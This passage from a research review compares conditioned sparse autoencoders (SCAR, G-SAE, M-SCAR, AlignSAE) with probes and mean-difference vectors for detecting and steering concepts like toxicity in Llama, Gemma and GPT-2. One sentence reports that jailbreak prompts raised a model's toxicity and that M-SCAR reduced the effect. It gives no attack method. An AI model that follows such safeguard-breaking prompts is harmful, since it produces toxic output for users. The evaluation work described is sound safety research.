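| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Private data | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

These "success rates" average two scores, one for the concept and one for the quality of the language, which Llama 3.1 70B judges. For toxicity, the concept score is 1 minus the Perspective API's rating, so the evaluation again relies on the classifier that supplied the training labels. Fluent, harmless text scores near the maximum without any steering, which is why plain Llama 3 8B already scores 0.89.

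For private data, the concept score is the percentage by which steering reduces privacy violations. Unsteered text scores zero on this measure, so its combined score of 0.41 must come from a language score of about 0.82. If the language score stayed at that level under steering, G-SAE's 0.53 would mean 24 per cent fewer violations and the ordinary SAE's 0.47 would mean 12 per cent fewer. Most violations would therefore remain even with G-SAE.

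G-SAE's lead on toxicity is only 0.01, with no margin of error given, and DiffVec ties with it on two concepts at once. DiffVec computed its toxicity vector from 120 examples and its style vector from 20. The lead on style is larger, at 0.72 against 0.66. A second LLM judge, which compared the texts in pairs, also preferred G-SAE's.

In the SCAR experiments, steering with the ordinary SAE produced nonsense. Rescaling the column to the length of the activation brings it within 0.03 of G-SAE on toxicity, which supports the suspicion that the earlier failure was mainly due to scale. The result also suggests that isolation matters less for steering than for detection, since a latent with an FMS of 0.26, barely above that of a useless one, still supplied a good direction.

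Härle and colleagues attribute the toxicity result to γ, which adjusts the steering to how strongly the concept is present. But by their rule, γ is always 1 when steering a single concept, so it can't explain a gain in that case.

The published examples show differences that the averages don't show. One prompt ends with 'calling Anderson a "stupid', and the unsteered model completes the insult. With G-SAE, the model continues with "visitor" and describes a meeting, and the text scores 0.01 for toxicity. With the ordinary SAE, it continues with "person", then repeats the prompt and the phrase, and the text scores 0.63.

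G-SAE reduced toxicity by 91 per cent on the base version of Llama 3 8B, 87 per cent on the chat-tuned version, 86 per cent on Llama 3 70B and 93 per cent on Google's Gemma 2 9B. These reductions are far larger than SCAR's average of about 15 per cent, though the two papers did not run a direct comparison. Grammar and spelling got worse by about 1 per cent on the three smaller models and by 12 per cent on the 70B model. The researchers also used α = −0.4 on the 70B model, so a value closer to zero might have avoided some of the loss.

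They also note that the method needs labels before training, that these may be scarce, and that labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical. In earlier trials, giving the conditioning loss more weight made the concepts clearer but the reconstruction slightly worse. For future work, they propose a loss that discourages latents from overlapping, and arranging latents in a hierarchy.

### Using several latents for one concept

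A few months after the follow-up, the group took the opposite approach and allowed each concept to have as many latents as necessary. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025) uses the new steering rule, with its rescaled decoder columns, but applies it to ordinary pretrained SAEs. The system uses labelled tokens to find each concept's latents after training, treats a concept as true when its latents pass a threshold, and then applies user-written rules. For example, if "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all active, it can infer "Golden Gate Bridge" and steer the model towards it.

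On BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of unsafe content, balanced accuracy in detecting them was 73 per cent with one latent per concept, 79 per cent with a weighted group of latents and 83 per cent with a small decision tree. For terrorism, it rose from 52 per cent, close to chance, to 86 per cent. A single latent of an ordinary SAE evidently misses much of a concept like this. Helff and colleagues did not include G-SAE, so their results don't show whether conditioning makes the extra latents unnecessary.

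The reasoning results are more striking but harder to interpret. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent, even on puzzles that need five steps. But a separate logic program, loaded with each puzzle's rules, did the deduction and then steered the model to the answer, while the unaided models had to do the deduction themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the latents are reliable enough to feed such a program, but provides little evidence about the model's own reasoning.

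A test with indirect descriptions is better evidence for detection. The task was to match the colours of a train's cars to a country's flag. The researchers found the latents for colours using texts that name them, then replaced the names with phrases such as "colored like a tomato". Accuracy fell from 94 to 86 per cent with Gemma 2 9B and from 75 to 63 per cent with Llama.

### Hierarchies of concepts

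If toxicity is a family of narrower concepts, an autoencoder could have a general latent for it and more specific ones beneath. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether SAEs learn such structures. Friedrich and Kersting, who worked on SCAR and G-SAE, are co-authors. The study uses images instead of text, and all six types of SAE it examines learn without concept labels, so it does not test G-SAE.

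The researchers first set out seven requirements. For a parent latent "tennis" with the children "tennis racket" and "tennis serve", they are:

- People can understand what each latent stands for.
- Each child is more specific than its parent.
- The children of one parent are similar to each other.
- When a child is active, the parent is active too.
- When both are active, the parent is on average at least as strong.
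- When the parent is active, at least one child usually is as well.
- The parent's strength rises with that of its children.

Each requirement can be measured without human labels. For the second, the researchers compare how similar the images that activate each latent are to one another, assuming that more specific latents respond to more similar images. For the fourth, they measure the share of images with an active child in which the parent is also active.

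Most SAEs don't have an explicit hierarchy, so the researchers built one. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active in roughly 90 per cent of cases where the child was. For SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it.

About a third of an ordinary SAE's latents formed a hierarchy, in which child latents were more specific than their parents and similar to each other. Nearly all the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a "Matryoshka" SAE, which learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity at once and placed over 1,100 latents on the third level or below. One branch leads from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also covered angels, presumably because of their wings, and a "pool" latent covered both swimming pools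 and billiard tables, which share little besides the English word.

An SAE with a built-in hierarchy did worse in one respect, because its children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. Parents and children were still active together, as the design requires.

The main obstacle was absorption, in which a specific latent partly or fully replaces a general one. In the form already known, the general latent switches off. For example, the tennis latent switches off when the racket latent is active. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" form, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger. The rule for building the hierarchies excludes most cases of the first form because it doesn't link a child to a parent that often switches off when the child is active. The hierarchies therefore show less absorption than the SAEs contain. The researchers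 suspect that the pressure to keep few latents active causes both forms, and suggest accepting less sparsity.

Absorption would be a serious fault in a toxicity detector, because the general toxicity latent would be weakest on texts with an obvious slur. Conditioning might prevent this, since the loss pushes that latent towards 1 on every toxic text, even when a more specific latent is active. Neither study trained an autoencoder with labels for both the general concept and its parts, which would be needed to test this.

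## Does the method beat simpler ones, and does it reveal what the model itself represents?

SCAR and G-SAE need labelled text. The same text can be used to detect the concept with a linear probe and steer the model with a difference of means. Both methods are much simpler and don't require an autoencoder.

### Simpler ways to use the labels

A linear probe calculates a number p from the activation x just as SCAR's conditioning does:

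p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

The weights w and the constant b are trained on the labels with the same cross-entropy loss. In SCAR, the weights also have to help reconstruct the activation. Given the same activations and labels, a fully trained probe must therefore fit the training data at least as well as h₀ does. On new text, h₀ could do better, for example if the reconstruction task keeps it from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The SCAR paper doesn't test this, and in the detection results for G-SAE, it is compared with SAEs trained without labels.

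A difference of means needs no training at all. One averages the activations of texts with the concept, does the same for texts without it, and subtracts:

d = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

Adding α · d to an activation steers the model. The product x · d can also serve as a detection score.

The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. A probe learns the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. But the concept raises only the first entry, so the direction to add when steering is (1, 0), which is what the difference of means gives. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a similar argument for looking for a concept's direction in an SAE's decoder rather than its encoder.

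SCAR also uses separate directions for the two tasks, and its decoder column is closely related to the difference of means. If an autoencoder had a single latent, equal to 1 for every text with the concept and 0 for every other text, the decoder column that minimized squared reconstruction error would be exactly d. In a real autoencoder, other latents account for part of the difference. This could make the column cleaner if they capture things that merely accompany the concept, or weaker if they capture some of the concept itself. The similarity between the column and d may help explain why G-SAE's lead over DiffVec was so small on toxicity.

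### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with ordinary SAEs on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, drawn from the published descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for these models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained it. The detection test also included harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

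The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept while the method tried to bring the concept into the answer. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

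| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Ordinary SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Ordinary SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

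The ordinary SAE did worse than the difference of means on both tasks. In detection, though, most of the gap came from the choice of latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose one, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only 0.023 below the probe. A classifier that just counts words scored 0.914, so the task was fairly easy for any method with labels, and gaps this small are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on harder concepts.

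The better detectors were not better at steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than both. The noise example predicts this pattern.

AxBench does not directly test SCAR or G-SAE, because it uses SAEs trained without labels. It also measures how well a method adds a concept, whereas the Darmstadt group mostly tried to remove toxicity. The method in AxBench most similar to SCAR is ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced themselves. ReFT-r1 learns one vector from labelled examples and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer. Unlike SCAR and G-SAE, it trains on the model's output, adjusting the vector so that adding it makes the desired responses more probable. ReFT-r1 steered more than twice as well as the difference of means, which makes it a strong baseline for any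 conditioned SAE.

Prompting did even better, but it depends on a model that follows instructions. The Gemma models in AxBench were trained to do this, but the base version of Llama 3 8B, which much of the Darmstadt work uses, was not. For someone running a chat model, prompting is the obvious thing to try first.

### Later comparisons

Jørgensen and Hansen offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They suspected that the published descriptions of the latents were at fault, so they relabelled the latents of Gemma 2 9B's SAEs using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic. For each latent, they measured how much of each post it was active on and looked for the tag that best matched its activity. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs per forum and chose a steering strength for each pair.

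On several forums, the SAE latents then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and prompting also improved with the new tags, so easier concepts may explain part of the gain. The selection also favours the SAE, since it keeps only concepts for which a good latent exists. A developer may need to control toxicity even if the SAE has no good latent for it, and conditioning is meant for that situation.

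Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found no overall winner between ordinary SAE latents and mean differences. Xie tested Gemma 2 models and chose each latent by comparing prompts with and without the desired behaviour. Across four sets of maths problems and two model sizes, the SAE latent won seven of eight comparisons. For writing in JSON, a structured data format, the mean difference succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the best SAE latent 44 per cent. For writing in capitals, the SAE latent succeeded 82 per cent of the time and the mean difference 66 per cent. Appending a single word such as "Since" to the maths prompts came within 2.5 percentage points of the SAE latent every time, which suggests that much of the latent's benefit on maths may come from how the answer begins.

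The methods can also be combined. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* uses the SAE latents that best distinguish texts that contain a concept from those that don't to clean up the vectors from a probe or a difference of means. This raised steering success by 4 to 16 per cent. An SAE may therefore help improve a supervised vector even where its own latents are not the best choice.

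### One module for several concepts

Härle and colleagues present SCAR as "a single trained module" for both detection and steering, and G-SAE extends this to several concepts at known positions. A single module is convenient, but simple methods can do much the same. For Llama 3 8B, a probe and a difference of means together take about 8,200 numbers per concept, while SCAR's autoencoder has about 201 million weights. In use, a conditioned latent can also be reduced to two vectors, an encoder row and a decoder column. Wu and colleagues point out that separately trained vectors have an advantage, because a developer can add a concept without retraining the others.

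The rest of the autoencoder is useful if someone wants to read its other latents, or if training all its parts together produces better vectors. Two outside groups have built methods that are relevant to this question.

Saurish Srivastava and colleagues, at Princeton and the research programme Algoverse, extended SCAR to eight concepts at once in Llama 3 8B: toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, from July 2025, calls the result M-SCAR. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both toxicity and style, far better than an ordinary SAE's and comparable to that of SCAR modules trained on one concept each. Sharing an autoencoder therefore seems to weaken detection only slightly at this scale. The comparison does not include a probe, and AxBench's 0.940 comes from different data, so the figures don't show whether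 M-SCAR or a probe would detect these concepts better.

M-SCAR also steered two concepts together, making text more Shakespearean and less toxic, though the evidence is a set of examples. Prompts designed to break the model's safeguards raised the plain model's toxicity score from 0.30 to 0.85. With M-SCAR suppressing toxicity, the score rose only to 0.45. This is a large effect on tone, but a toxicity score would miss dangerous instructions that are worded politely.

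Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, changed the training itself. Their autoencoder first learns without labels, as an ordinary SAE does. A further round of training then ties each concept to its own latent, with three added losses:

L = L_SAE + λ₁ L_align + λ₂ L_leak + λ₃ L_value

L_SAE covers reconstruction and sparsity. L_align trains the correct concept latent to be the strongest. L_leak penalises concept latents for rising and falling together with the unlabelled ones, which SCAR's and G-SAE's losses do not discourage. L_value trains a small extra network to predict the first token of the model's answer from the concept latent.

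The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after training it on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were kinds of fact, such as birth date, university and employer. To test control, they asked for one fact and steered towards another. In one case they asked for a birth date, and adding the university latent's column changed the answer from "24, March, 1964" to "Wesleyan University". A swap counted only if the model gave that person's actual university, which is much stricter than checking whether the answer names any university.

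The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8 per cent, but the detailed results for the best layer give 84.7 per cent, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Success also depended on the steering strength, at 54 per cent for α = 1, 85 per cent for α = 2 and 23 per cent for α = 10. Without the leakage penalty, success was only 4.6 per cent even at the best strength. In this setting, training the other latents with this penalty made a large difference to the steering direction. It is less clear whether the penalty would matter as much for toxicity, since G-SAE steers well without one.

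Two-step questions, such as "Who is the friend of the mentor of Barbara?", were much harder to control. AlignSAE's swaps succeeded 7.86 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 2.7 per cent for an ordinary SAE. They also succeeded more often than swaps along a linear probe's weights, although the probe identified the concept almost perfectly. Because probes steered so badly in AxBench, a difference of means would have been a more demanding comparison.

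Yang and colleagues describe G-SAE as concurrent work and regard the agreement between two independent groups as support for training SAEs with labels. They argue that AlignSAE goes further because its swaps are a stronger test than FMS, it handles two-step questions, its latents predict the content of an answer, and it helps explain how concepts emerge during training. However, they did not run G-SAE, and their contrast with FMS leaves out G-SAE's own steering experiments. G-SAE also worked on natural text in models of up to 70 billion parameters, whereas AlignSAE was tested on templated biographies in GPT-2, which has 124 million.

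### Imposed and discovered concepts

Conditioning trains a latent to match whatever a person labels. Suppose a developer gave the label 1 to every text that is either toxic or Shakespearean. Training might well produce a latent that detects this mixture, and steering with it might make the output ruder and more archaic. This wouldn't show that the model has a single concept covering both. Similarly, a latent trained on a sensible label like toxicity doesn't show that the model has a single concept of toxicity, because the model may handle its parts separately.

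Yang and colleagues accept this limit for their own method, AlignSAE. They take its latents as evidence that a linear function can extract information about a concept from the activations. But they write that the one-to-one match between concepts and latents is "a product of the supervised training objective" and may not reflect how the model organises that information.

A conditioned latent can still reveal something about the model, because training it does not always succeed. In AlignSAE's biography test, the right latent was the strongest for only 24 per cent of questions at GPT-2's first layer, close to the 17 per cent expected by chance, but for all of them at layer 6. The labels and losses were the same at both layers, so the difference must come from the activations. While GPT-2 was learning the two-step questions, the match between latents and questions improved well before the model's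 accuracy on new questions did. A probe could support similar conclusions about what information is available at each layer.

The usual reply to the objection is that steering provides causal evidence. A detector might rely on a coincidence in its dataset, but if adding a direction makes the model write about baseball, the direction has a causal effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen make this argument for ordinary SAEs, and even say that successful steering would confirm a latent's "ground truth" label.

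Successful steering shows that later parts of the model respond to the direction, but not that the model represents the concept along that direction when nobody intervenes. In the Darmstadt group's toxicity test, vectors from DiffVec, an ordinary SAE and G-SAE all worked about equally well. Unless these vectors point in nearly the same direction, at most one of them can be the direction the model itself uses to represent toxicity. The intervention is also large relative to the activation, which may push the model into states it never reaches on its own. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage".

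Side effects weaken the inference further. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 ordinary SAE latents in each of four language models and concluded that the results are "rarely clean". Changing a latent in the same way can affect the output differently in different contexts, and it disturbs unrelated latents later in the model. Duan could partly predict these side effects before steering, for instance from how many other decoder columns lie close to the chosen latent's column. The study does not cover conditioned latents, but steering with them works the same way and could have the same side effects.

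Ordinary SAEs don't clearly show the model's own concepts either. Jørgensen and Hansen treat them as collections of linear probes whose labels are unknown. In SCAR a person chooses the concept, whereas the features an ordinary SAE learns depend on the training data, the sparsity setting and the random starting point.

As of 2026, researchers have not settled whether SAEs provide the right units. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that SAE latents separate concepts better than neurons do. Across four parts of speech, the overlap among the most active units fell from about 38 per cent for neurons to 18 per cent for latents. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons in the feed-forward modules are as sparse a basis as SAEs, which weakens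 one reason for training an SAE. Anthropic nevertheless continued to work on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 examined which features will steer a model, and the June 2026 update introduced a new SAE variant. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a move towards judging interpretability work by measurable tasks relevant to the safety of current models. By that standard, it matters little that SCAR's concepts come from people's labels, as long as its latents outperform a probe or a difference of means on the task.
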